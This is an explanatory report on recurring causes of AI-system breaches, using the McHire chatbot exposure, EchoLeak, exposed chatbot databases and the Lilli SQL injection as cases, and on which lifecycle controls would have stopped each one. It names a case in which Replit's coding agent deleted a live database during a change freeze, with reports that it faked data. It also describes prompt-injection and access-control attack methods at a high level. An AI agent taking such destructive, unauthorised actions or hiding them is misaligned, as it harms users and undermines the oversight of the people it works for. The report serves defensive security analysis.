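# Recurring causes of security breaches in deployed AI systems, and whether lifecycle controls prevent them

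## What a breach of an AI system is, and where controls can act

An AI system consists of a model together with the software, data stores, credentials, tools and people through which an organization uses it. Hospitals, banks, retailers and law firms run such systems on sensitive records, and many of the systems can also send messages, change files or query databases. A breach occurs when someone or something reaches, discloses, changes or destroys data, accounts or systems without authorization. Which safeguard would have helped depends on the cause, which may be an old one, such as a password that nobody changed, or a new one, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that a model reads and follows.

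### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

The June 2025 breach of McDonald's recruitment platform, McHire, is unusually well documented because both the people who got in and the company that ran the software published accounts. Applicants on McHire chat with Olivia, a bot built by the software company Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and shift preferences and gives them a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining the platform and describe what they did in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

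They applied for a job, got stuck waiting for a human reviewer, and tried prompt injection on Olivia. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The attempt failed; Olivia seemed to choose its replies from a fixed list. They then tried the sign-in page for restaurant owners. The page directed McDonald's staff to single sign-on (one login for many services), but it also had a small link for Paradox.ai's team. Through that link, they logged in with 123456 as both username and password, which gave them an administrator account for a test restaurant.

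That account held almost nothing of value, since the restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai staff. But when the researchers viewed their own test application, they noticed that the page fetched it from an internal interface by its number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, they received a stranger's details. The server accepted the request from a logged-in account without checking whether that account was allowed to see the record, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Each reply contained the applicant's name, e-mail address, phone number, home address and form entries. It also contained an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another's data or functions. An intruder could have used this token to log in as the applicant.

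Carroll and Curry put the exposure at more than 64 million applicants. But according to Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025), most of the chat records had no link to a candidate and held no personal information, and the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which identified real people. The 64 million figure is close to the record number of the researchers' own test application, so it probably counts accessible chats rather than applicants. Neither account establishes how many people were involved in those chats.

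### The parts of a deployed system

Microsoft's security guidance for cloud customers describes an AI application as a model that processes a user's input, software that coordinates the work, outside data sources such as databases or the web, and plug-ins through which the application can operate other services. A slightly finer division helps in tracing a breach. The model turns input into output. Its instructions, usually text that the operator writes and the user never sees, set out its task. A document store holds the files and records the system uses. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as sending an e-mail. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that determine who and what can get in. Hosting covers the servers, the network and the interfaces open to the outside.

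Any of these may come from a supplier. An AI system's supply chain consists of the outside vendors, packages, plug-ins, models and datasets it depends on. Staff sometimes add to it by using AI tools for work without the organization's approval, which is known as shadow AI.

The McHire breach came from failures in a credential and in the interface to the stored chats, not in the model. Both belonged to a supplier, Paradox.ai. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), Paradox.ai would be an application provider, a company that builds AI applications for end users and is responsible for the controls in its own infrastructure and products. The customer still bears some responsibility. In Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, Tony Smales of the consultancy ThinOps placed the first duty of care on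 Paradox.ai, but he also argued that McDonald's should have demanded proof, before launch, that no default login remained. Adam Pilton of the security firm Heimdal said such logins usually remain because vendor and customer each assume that the other will change the password.

### Vulnerability, incident, breach and harm

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use. An incident is any event that disturbs or threatens a system's security, whether or not data gets out. A breach is an incident in which a person or program does something it isn't authorized to do. McHire had a vulnerability for as long as the forgotten account, last used in 2019, stayed open, and the breach occurred when two outsiders opened other people's records.

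A breach can occur without realized harm. Realized harm means that a real party suffered the consequence, such as a patient whose file a criminal sold or a firm whose database an agent erased. A demonstrated flaw means that a researcher showed that an attack works on a product, but no victim has been documented. In the McHire case, the researchers saw the details of five real applicants, so it was a small breach by the definition above. But they reported it at once, and Paradox.ai says its records show no other outsider using the account. McHire therefore counts as a demonstrated flaw when assessing harm.

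Catalogues do not always make this distinction. The AI Incident Database's *McDonald's AI hiring tool's password '123456' exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025) is a press report filed under an incident title that repeats the 64 million figure, and anyone adding up such entries could mistake a warning for a catastrophe. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned from the consultancy Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, also lists real attacks and proofs of concept together among its 23 case studies. One of them is PoisonGPT, an openly available language model that staff at the firm Mithril Security altered to give false information and uploaded to a public model library to expose a weakness in the supply chain. The case study describes what might have happened to users but does not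 name any who were harmed.

### Four roles of AI in a breach

An AI system can be the target of an attack, as when someone steals a model or corrupts its training data. It can be the route to data, when an outsider reaches records through a chatbot, its tools or the surrounding software. It can also cause the harm itself, without being attacked, if an agent deletes files or sends them to the wrong person. Finally, an outside attacker can use AI as a tool, for instance to write deceptive e-mails or to search for weak points in systems that may contain no AI. This last case is at the boundary of the subject, because the defences against it are part of the victim's ordinary security, and safeguards in the lifecycle of the victim's own AI system may have no effect on it.

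McHire falls under the route to data, though it is debatable whether it was an AI breach. The UK research classes a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it arises only because machine learning is present, and as a software vulnerability if it would persist without any AI. Some weaknesses count as both. Under that test, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology files weak authentication under software alone and insecure interfaces under both. So at least half of what went wrong at McHire, the weak authentication, could have happened on any website with a login page.

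This case is still worth including because the chatbot gathered the data, and a leak harms applicants just as much when the model itself is sound. But someone who counts only attacks on models will exclude cases like this and reach a different answer about what usually causes AI breaches.

### Four stages at which controls act

A lifecycle control is a safeguard that an organization applies while it designs, trains, deploys or monitors an AI system.

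At the design stage, builders decide what the system may access and on whose behalf. They do this mainly through access control, which uses software to enforce rules on who or what may read data or take an action. A sound design applies those rules to every record and follows least privilege, which means giving a user, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. It also keeps test accounts away from live data.

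Developers can protect the training stage by removing personal details from the training data, isolating the machines that run the training, and checking the data for signs of tampering. Before release, they can attack the model themselves to find weaknesses.

A deployed AI system runs among an organization's other computers, so IC3's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), US government guidance, advises organizations to check that the surrounding IT environment is sound before adding the AI system. This means removing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity besides the password (multifactor authentication), and giving each connected program its own narrowly limited access token.

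Monitoring covers everything afterwards: logging requests and raising an alarm at odd patterns, installing security patches, closing accounts that nobody uses.

Published guides divide the lifecycle in similar but not identical ways. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organization RAND, uses the phases design, develop, deploy and operate. The UK research uses design, development, deployment and maintenance. The names correspond, but the phases differ in content, as the table shows.

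| Stage | Example controls | Place in Hodgson and colleagues | Place of the matching weakness in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Permission rules for data; least privilege; separated networks | Design | Design |
| Training | Less personal data in training sets; isolated training machines; checks for tampering | Develop | Design (data collection, labelling) and development |
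| Deployment | Multifactor authentication; limited access tokens; hardened interfaces | Design for multifactor authentication; operate for tokens and interfaces | Design for weak logins; deployment for interfaces and cloud settings |
| Monitoring | Logs and alarms; security patches; retirement of old accounts | Mostly operate | Mostly maintenance |

The widest gap is at deployment. In RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, all six priority controls for the deploy phase protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. These controls suit a company that owns a valuable model, but a restaurant chain that rents a chatbot has no weights to protect, and most of the advice it needs when the chatbot goes live is listed under "operate". The guide also sorts its controls into 15 families, 11 of which, including access control, appear in all four phases. An organization can therefore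 use the phases to decide when to start applying a safeguard, but seldom to decide when to stop.

Neither scheme has a separate phase for decommissioning. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* adds "secure end of life" as a fifth phase and notes that international frameworks define the AI lifecycle differently. The government added this principle, which covers the decommissioning of models and systems, when it revised the code after a public call for evidence. It also planned to take the code to the European standards body ETSI, whose *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) now sets minimum requirements for the whole lifecycle.

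These guides are based more on judgement than on measurement. RAND ordered its controls by a weighted sum of the published threats each is supposed to address. The UK team reviewed the literature and interviewed two experts and five client organizations, but declined to rank the vulnerabilities because it thought any ranking would be subjective. Only tests and case histories can establish how often a given control stops a breach.

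### Which control would have stopped the McHire breach

A control can prevent a breach, limit what an intruder can reach, or detect the breach so that someone can respond. Much confusion about whether a safeguard "works" comes from treating these as the same thing. For example, an alarm that sounds after an intruder has taken the data detects the breach but does not prevent it.

A permission check on each record, built in at the design stage, would have prevented the exposure of applicants' records. The researchers could still have logged in with the weak password, but they would have seen only an empty test restaurant. Keeping test accounts separate from live data would have had much the same effect for this account, though not for others.

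Training controls are not relevant to this case, because the record numbers would have been just as easy to change even if Olivia had been trained on perfectly clean data.

The password should have been removed at deployment. Several specialists quoted in Communications of the ACM name strong unique passwords, single sign-on and multifactor authentication as the missing controls, and any of these would probably have kept Carroll and Curry out. But Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, that it had required single sign-on with multifactor authentication since 2020. It had also tightened its password rules, but neither measure was applied to the old account.

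A better login would also have left the second flaw in place. Carroll and Curry point out that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have fetched the same records. That includes a great many restaurant managers. It also includes anyone with a stolen login, whom a strong login rule does little to stop. Krebs on Security found that malware on a Paradox.ai developer's own device had stolen hundreds of passwords in late June 2025, including a login for the company's single sign-on service, along with a browser cookie marked valid until December. Paradox.ai said that few of the passwords still worked, and nothing connects the theft to McHire.

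Paradox.ai ran penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, but none of them found the missing check at McHire. RAND's guide lists regular penetration tests first among its design controls for algorithms, and the first threat it lists for them to address is "broken object level authorization", another name for that missing check. Paradox.ai had also passed audits against two well-known security standards in 2019, but it later told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet its internal standards at the time of those audits.

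Monitoring could have prevented the login, since a periodic review of dormant accounts would have closed this one years earlier. An alarm on the first login since 2019 would have detected the intrusion while it was under way. An alarm on one account reading record after record might well not have gone off after seven records, but would have had a good chance of catching a thief copying millions. The company learned of the intrusion from the researchers, who could find no security contact and e-mailed people chosen almost at random. The login stopped working an hour and three quarters after the e-mail.

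The root cause of a breach is the condition whose removal would have stopped the event, as far as the evidence shows. Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) describes the whole system as compromised by the password. Fixing the password would have stopped these two visitors, but adding the missing permission check would have protected the applicants from everyone with a login. The missing check is therefore the better candidate for the root cause, and design is the stage at which a control would have done the most good.

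## How breaches are classified, and what the counts show

Catalogs of AI breaches differ on whether to include cases like McHire. Some list harmful events, while others list product flaws or methods of attack, so a case can appear in one catalog and not another. Two cases from the summer of 2025 illustrate the difference. In June, the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could let a crafted e-mail make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send a user's internal data to an outsider. In July, a coding agent on the development platform Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes.

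### Databases of incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive in which human editors group press articles and other public reports by event. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played an important part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Their test is whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. The database includes McHire, although it is a doubtful entry by that test.

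An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system stopped the damage, such as a bank employee who steps in before the victim of a voice-cloning scam sends money. If a vulnerability has not yet led to any such event, editors file it as an "issue", which gets no incident number. They record allegations without judging whether each is true.

The archive has grown quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports over 750 incidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) lists more than 1,500 entries as of July 2026.

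They also list more than 16,600 for the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The monitor is so large because software compiles it from articles by outside news outlets. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that including an article does not mean endorsing it. The software labels each article an incident if harm occurred or a hazard if harm could plausibly occur, and generates a reason for the label.

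These labels are unreliable for reports of security research. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024) covers demonstrations at a security conference. Its generated text for one article describes "actual harms", while its text for another describes only a hazard. In the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), the generated reason describes a researcher's attack as "realized". The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) combines two unrelated events in one record, a Copilot flaw and sexualized images produced by the chatbot Grok. The title of the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) refers to leaks, but the summary describes vulnerabilities that a security firm discovered and two vendors patched.

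A third general collection, the AIAAIC Repository, has human curators and a broader scope. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that it includes controversies as well as incidents, and covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. The paper compared all three collections and found that none consistently requires the facts an investigator would want about an agent, such as how the problem entered the system, what tools the agent could use and whether a safeguard worked.

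### Flaws and methods of attack

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which is older than any of these databases, catalogs software flaws. Since 1999 it has assigned each one an identifier so that vendors and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. Bieringer and colleagues point out that one vulnerability may lead to several incidents, and that several vulnerabilities may combine in one incident. A vulnerability may also lead to no incidents, so the number of CVEs does not measure the number of breaches.

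MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS is mainly a vocabulary for describing attacks, but it also contained 31 case studies as of July 2026.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications (those built around AI agents) in December 2025. Kumar and colleagues use the list to index their record of events, though the list is not itself a record of events either. For each category, they set a minimum that the evidence must show, paraphrased here.

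| Code | OWASP category | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text or content redirects the agent's aims or actions |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegation or inherited permissions |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A hostile or altered plug-in, package, model, dataset or update |
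| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code runs by a path that should not allow it |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects the agent's later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone fakes, alters or intercepts a message between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A fault spreads across agents, sessions or workflows |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it |
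| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully outside its intended function or authorized scope |

The categories overlap. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes to 451 records, an average of just over two each, and warn against reading the totals as a ranking of risks.

### Why EchoLeak is a demonstration and Replit is realized harm

Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability in January 2025, reported it to Microsoft and published the details only after a fix, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The security firm Field Effect gives its severity score, which measures how bad an attack could be, as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone used it against a real target. Replit's agent, by contrast, deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to the customer's posts cited by Fortune (2025).

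| Scheme | EchoLeak | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press reports, apparently without an incident number | Incident 1152 |
| OECD monitor | Similar Copilot findings carry both labels, harm and hazard | Incident, with economic or property harm and reputational harm |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | No numbered flaw in the reports |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection | No attacker, so no attack technique |
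| OWASP list | Fits goal hijack | Fits tool misuse or rogue agents |
| Agent Incident Registry | Demonstrated | Realized |

The classifications in the ATLAS and OWASP rows come from applying the definitions above to the published facts; the other rows follow the schemes' own records. The AI Incident Database lists BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) and Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) as reports with no incident attached, which fits the editors' rule about vulnerabilities. The database's *Incident 1152* qualifies its account of the Replit deletion with "reportedly". The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) labels the deletion an incident because it directly harmed property and business operations.

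Kumar and colleagues classified EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer. The academic paper they cite for it has "real-world" in its title. That fairly describes the target, a shipped product that many companies used, but doesn't establish whether anyone was harmed.

A scheme built for security reporting might treat the two cases the opposite way. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety reporting covers harm that an AI system does to others, while security reporting assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness and an operator who is harmed as a result. EchoLeak involved a weakness that an attacker could have exploited, but Replit involved no attacker or exploit. A catalogue limited to attacks would therefore omit Replit, the only one of the two cases in which somebody lost data.

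### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry is the largest collection of AI agent events that separates demonstrated events from realized ones. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a supporting verbatim quotation.

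The records are sorted by how each event became public. In responsible disclosure, someone reports a flaw in a shipped product or service so that the vendor can fix it. A research demonstration is a test led by researchers. The right half of the table covers only cases where the system was generative, such as one built on a language model, and the agent itself acted. Those figures are sums from a finer breakdown in the paper.

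| How the event surfaced | All records | With realized harm | Generative agents that acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up more than half of the registry but only five of the 184 cases of realized harm. In one of the five, a researcher's test ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. In another, Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories from its cache, including working passwords or keys.

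The share of records that involve realized harm is 38% in the full registry and 24% among generative agents that acted, but it depends heavily on how much researchers publish. If they disclosed more in one year, the share would fall even if deployed agents were no safer. Embrace The Red, an independent research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records about generative agents, and excluding it raises their share from 24% to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

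Because of the same effect, the records don't show that greater autonomy leads to more harm, and Kumar and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion. Realized harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous generative agents and 8% of those on assistants that mostly answer questions, but most of the assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm.

Comparing the two halves of the table with the paper's other counts shows that 44 of the 92 failures without an adversary were failures of physical machines with non-generative AI. These may be serious accidents, but they don't help much in explaining how data leaks from a hospital's or a bank's AI system. Among generative agents the figure is 34 of 38, so the pattern holds in a smaller sample.

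The registry counts a malware campaign as one record, however many people it hits. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no independent measure of how often two people would agree. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed, which makes the registry nearly useless for judging whether controls work. The paper discloses these limits, along with a conflict of interest, since its authors work for a company that sells security products for agents and stands to gain from a long list of agent failures. Readers can check the records using the public list of sources and the evidence rule, but they can't tell whether a different curator would have searched elsewhere.

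### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a smaller catalogue, ROGUE-AI, to find incidents they could re-run as experiments. AI agents searched the web and collected 253 incidents first reported since January 2025. Other agents then checked each record against the most detailed source available, such as the company's own account, and corrected 76 of them. Two more records conflicted with their sources. One came from a news story about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster's investigation blamed on human error. Another seven records remained unconfirmed.

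Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 met the inclusion rule. The rule requires that an action the agent chose caused the harm or served the attacker's purpose, and that the incident can be reproduced without training a model. This suits the experiments, but it affects which incidents are counted. Wang and colleagues exclude failures of the vendor's own infrastructure, so a plain database exposure does not qualify, and neither does McHire, where the chatbot chose no action. They also exclude incidents in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted. The training condition makes cases of corrupted training data less likely to qualify.

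Untrusted instructions, the root cause of prompt injection, account for 82 of the 199 incidents, or 41%. High-impact actions taken without a human check ("unchecked authority") and agents that left their scope account for 27 each. Actions on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient, account for 25, and malicious or altered components for 21.

Prompt injection was rare among incidents that did harm in the wild, although it looks like the leading danger when all incidents are counted together. It accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, but only two of the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker. Their most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), and the most common harm was lost data (32), compared with 10 cases of disclosed data. The remaining 38 incidents came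 from vendors' own evaluations and from threat reports about attack campaigns.

Two language models from different vendors assigned these labels, and a third settled most disagreements. When Wang and colleagues had the 72 incidents relabelled by a model that could not see the original labels, the new labels matched the originals on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the root cause in 55. Even if the original labels were wrong in all six disputed cases about attackers, at least 56 of the 72 incidents would still have no attacker. The root-cause labels are less reliable. The labelling guide gives breaking a code freeze as an example of disregarding an instruction, but it also has a category for acting on the wrong database, and the Replit deletion could plausibly fit either.

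Failures without an attacker do not dominate the Agent Incident Registry in the same way. Of its 81 cases in which a generative agent's actions caused actual harm, 44 came from attacks in the wild and 34 from failures without an adversary. Different entry rules probably explain part of the gap. Kumar and colleagues include cases in which an adversary operated the agent, while Wang and colleagues exclude malicious owners and put campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. The registry also goes back to 2022. So the claim that most harm by agents involves no attacker holds for agents working for a legitimate user, in incidents that became public since 2025, but extending it to breaches of AI systems in general would be a mistake.

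### What breached organizations report

A 2026 study by IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, covers 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, across 17 industries and 16 countries, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Roughly one in five, or about 120, reported an attack on their AI models or applications.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) lists compromised connected APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), vulnerable applications and cloud misconfiguration as frequent root causes of breaches. IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding environment rather than flaws in a particular model. It gives no shares for the three causes, so they cannot be ranked. The most expensive types of AI incident were model inversion, which reconstructs sensitive training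 data from a model's answers, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million, but these averages don't show how often either occurred.

IBM defines an AI-related breach as an attack on models or applications, which excludes cases where an agent destroys data unprompted. A company in Replit's position would therefore not belong in the fifth of the sample with AI-related breaches. IBM also sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the results of such a survey.

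*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined previous reports with new ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many of these incidents also stemmed from failure to follow established security and privacy practices. Grosse and colleagues thought access control might help somewhat against direct attacks on AI. The collection is small and predates most of today's agents, so it is more useful as history than as a measure of present risk. It does show that ordinary lapses were already prominent when AI systems mostly made predictions or answered questions.

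### Why the sources disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who reports breaches. Researchers publish attacks that they have made work, and prompt injection suits them because they can test it on their own accounts without hurting anyone. Companies have less reason to publicize a breach. Bieringer and colleagues note that most databases rely on press articles instead of reports from the affected organizations, and Kumar and colleagues add that vendors with well-developed disclosure programs become more visible than others. These vendors can therefore look worse than companies that hide their flaws.

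Some kinds of harm are also easier to notice than others. The owner of a deleted database usually finds out soon, but a firm whose assistant has sent a document to an outside server may never know. The two cases of prompt injection among the 72 harmful incidents are only those that somebody noticed and made public, so the true number could be much higher. Another possible explanation for the low count is that few criminals try prompt injection. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on models, because the older methods are cheaper and more reliable. The public counts are consistent with both explanations.

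The rest of the difference comes from which incidents each source includes. EchoLeak fits in a catalogue of demonstrated attacks but not in a survey of breached companies, because no company is known to have been breached through it. Replit belongs in a catalogue of agents' actions but falls outside IBM's category. McHire, with its weak login and exposed interface, resembles the causes in IBM's report but doesn't meet the ROGUE-AI entry rule. Each of the three sources could be accurate about its own population and still differ from the others on what usually goes wrong.

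None of these sources counts the systems that had no breach, so their figures can't be used to calculate risk. Suppose nine in ten companies had a misconfigured cloud account. Then about nine in ten breached companies would have one too, even if the misconfiguration had nothing to do with the breaches. IBM found that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, but that isn't evidence of cause without the rate among organizations that had no breach. Aviation has had the same problem for decades. NASA collects voluntary safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, and it states that they cannot be used to estimate how often such problems occur. For AI systems, the missing figure would include every assistant that received a hostile e-mail and ignored it, but nobody reports those cases.

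## Exposed databases, weak logins and missing permission checks

IBM's survey found that weaknesses in the software around AI models were behind many breaches. Four cases from 2024 to 2026, in health care, retail, legal services and consulting, have enough published detail to show how such weaknesses expose data. In each case, an outsider could have reached confidential records without tricking a model.

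### Databases open to the internet

A chatbot's software usually saves each conversation in a database on another machine. The database should accept connections only from that software, and only with a password. It is exposed when someone both sets it up at an address that any computer on the internet can reach and leaves the password switched off. Anyone who finds the address can then list and copy the contents. The address is easy to find because scanning services constantly probe internet addresses and index the ones that respond.

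Serviceaide sells software that uses AI agents to manage IT support. One of its clients is Catholic Health, a hospital system in western New York. According to Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), information in a Catholic Health database was publicly available from 19 September to 5 November 2024. The HIPAA Journal, a news site about US health privacy law, reports that the database required no login and held data on 483,126 patients. The data could include names, Social Security numbers, medical and insurance details, prescriptions, and usernames with passwords.

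Serviceaide learned of the exposure on 15 November, ten days after it had ended. The notice doesn't explain who found the database or why the exposure stopped when it did. The company found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but could not rule it out. How reassuring this is depends on whether the database logged who read it, which the notice doesn't mention.

The HIPAA Journal's *Serviceaide Pays $1.8 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation* describes an intruder with access to the company's network on the same dates. This conflicts with the notice, which is the better source, and with the journal's *Serviceaide Facing Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Over 483K-Record Data Breach* (2025), which describes an unsecured database. Serviceaide denied wrongdoing when it agreed to settle, and the final hearing was due on 16 September 2026. Patients could claim up to $5,000 for documented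 losses or take about $50 instead, so the settlement isn't evidence that anyone misused the data.

The retail case became public in March 2026. Jeremiah Fowler (2026), in *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, describes finding three databases with no password or encryption. Every file he sampled referred to Sears Home Services, a US appliance repair business, and the files mentioned its AI assistant, Samantha. The databases contained 2,116,011 chat transcripts, 1,442,577 audio recordings of calls with their transcripts, and 207,381 scheduling logs and recordings, dating from 2024 to 2026. The files included customers' names, home addresses and e-mail addresses, and some had phone numbers.

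These counts add up to about 3.77 million, consistent with Fowler's total of 3.7 million. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, counts the recordings twice, because it gives 3.7 million chat transcripts and then lists 1.4 million recordings separately. Neither figure is a number of customers, since one person may have chatted several times and then phoned.

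Some transcripts linked to the matching recordings, and those links revealed the other databases. Fowler notified the parent company, Transformco, and public access ended the next day. He could not find out who ran the databases, how long they had been open or whether anyone else had found them. The person in charge of the chatbot never replied. No misuse is known, but only an internal investigation could determine whether there was any.

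### Interfaces that answer without a login

A web page loads and saves data by sending requests to endpoints, which are addresses that each handle one task, such as fetching a chat or saving a search. Users rarely see these requests, so a developer may require a login on the page but forget to require one at an endpoint behind it. The browser has to download the page's code, which contains the endpoint's address, so a visitor can find the address and send a request to it directly. If the endpoint doesn't check for a login, it returns the data.

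Filevine sells case-management software with AI features to law firms. In *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), a security researcher describes looking for an open demonstration site and finding a Filevine address set up for one law firm. The page never finished loading, but its code included an endpoint that recommended storage folders for a project. Without logging in, the researcher sent the endpoint a made-up project name and received folder suggestions and an access token. The token gave administrator rights over everything the firm kept on Box, an online file service.

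To confirm this, the researcher searched for the word "confidential", got nearly 100,000 hits and stopped testing. The post doesn't describe opening the files. The researcher also mentions millions of sensitive documents but gives no count.

The researcher reported the flaw on 27 October 2025, the day they found it, and Filevine confirmed the fix on 21 November. After talking with the company, the researcher wrote that the flaw affected one law firm and a non-production site (one outside the vendor's live service). That limits the number of clients at risk, but this firm was still exposed because the site gave out a working key to real files. Nobody has documented any misuse.

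The flaw at the consulting firm McKinsey gave access to a much larger store of data. McKinsey introduced its internal assistant, Lilli, in 2023, and more than 40,000 employees can use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare client work. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found the technical documentation for Lilli's interface on the open web. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login.

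One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the main database and was also vulnerable to SQL injection. Software uses the SQL language to give commands to many databases, and an injection occurs when it pastes a visitor's text into a command and the database executes part of that text. Lilli's developers had guarded against this in the search terms but not in the labels sent with them. Standard tools often overlook this variant, and CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, missed it.

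CodeWall claims that its agent gained read and write access to the whole database within two hours. By CodeWall's count, the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and a list of 728,000 files. CodeWall e-mailed McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability but none of the figures. McKinsey hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data. Both accounts may be true, since someone can count the messages in a database without reading them, and CodeWall says it looked at no more than it needed for its report. In the Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey says the company stored the files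 separately from the list of names and that the files were "never at risk".

CodeWall has a commercial reason to make the breach sound large. Its post invites potential customers to get in touch, and its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. But Price also told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the numbers. The flaw is well established, but the evidence for how much confidential material was accessible comes mostly from CodeWall.

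### Servers that check the user but not the record

A login establishes who is making a request. Each time someone requests a record, the software must also check whether that person is allowed to see it. This separate check is called authorization.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot numbers its conversations. Anna logs in, and her page requests conversation 5001, which is hers. The server confirms that her login is valid, finds the record and sends it. Anna changes the number in the request to 5002, a conversation in which another patient, Ben, described his symptoms. Her login is still valid, so a server that doesn't check whose conversation it is sends her Ben's. A short program could try every number and collect all the clinic's conversations.

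The fix is a small change that makes the server fetch record 5002 only if it belongs to Anna, and otherwise return nothing. But developers must include this check in every endpoint that reads or changes a record, and one omission is enough to cause a leak. Long random record numbers are harder to guess, but they don't help once a number appears in a shared link or a log.

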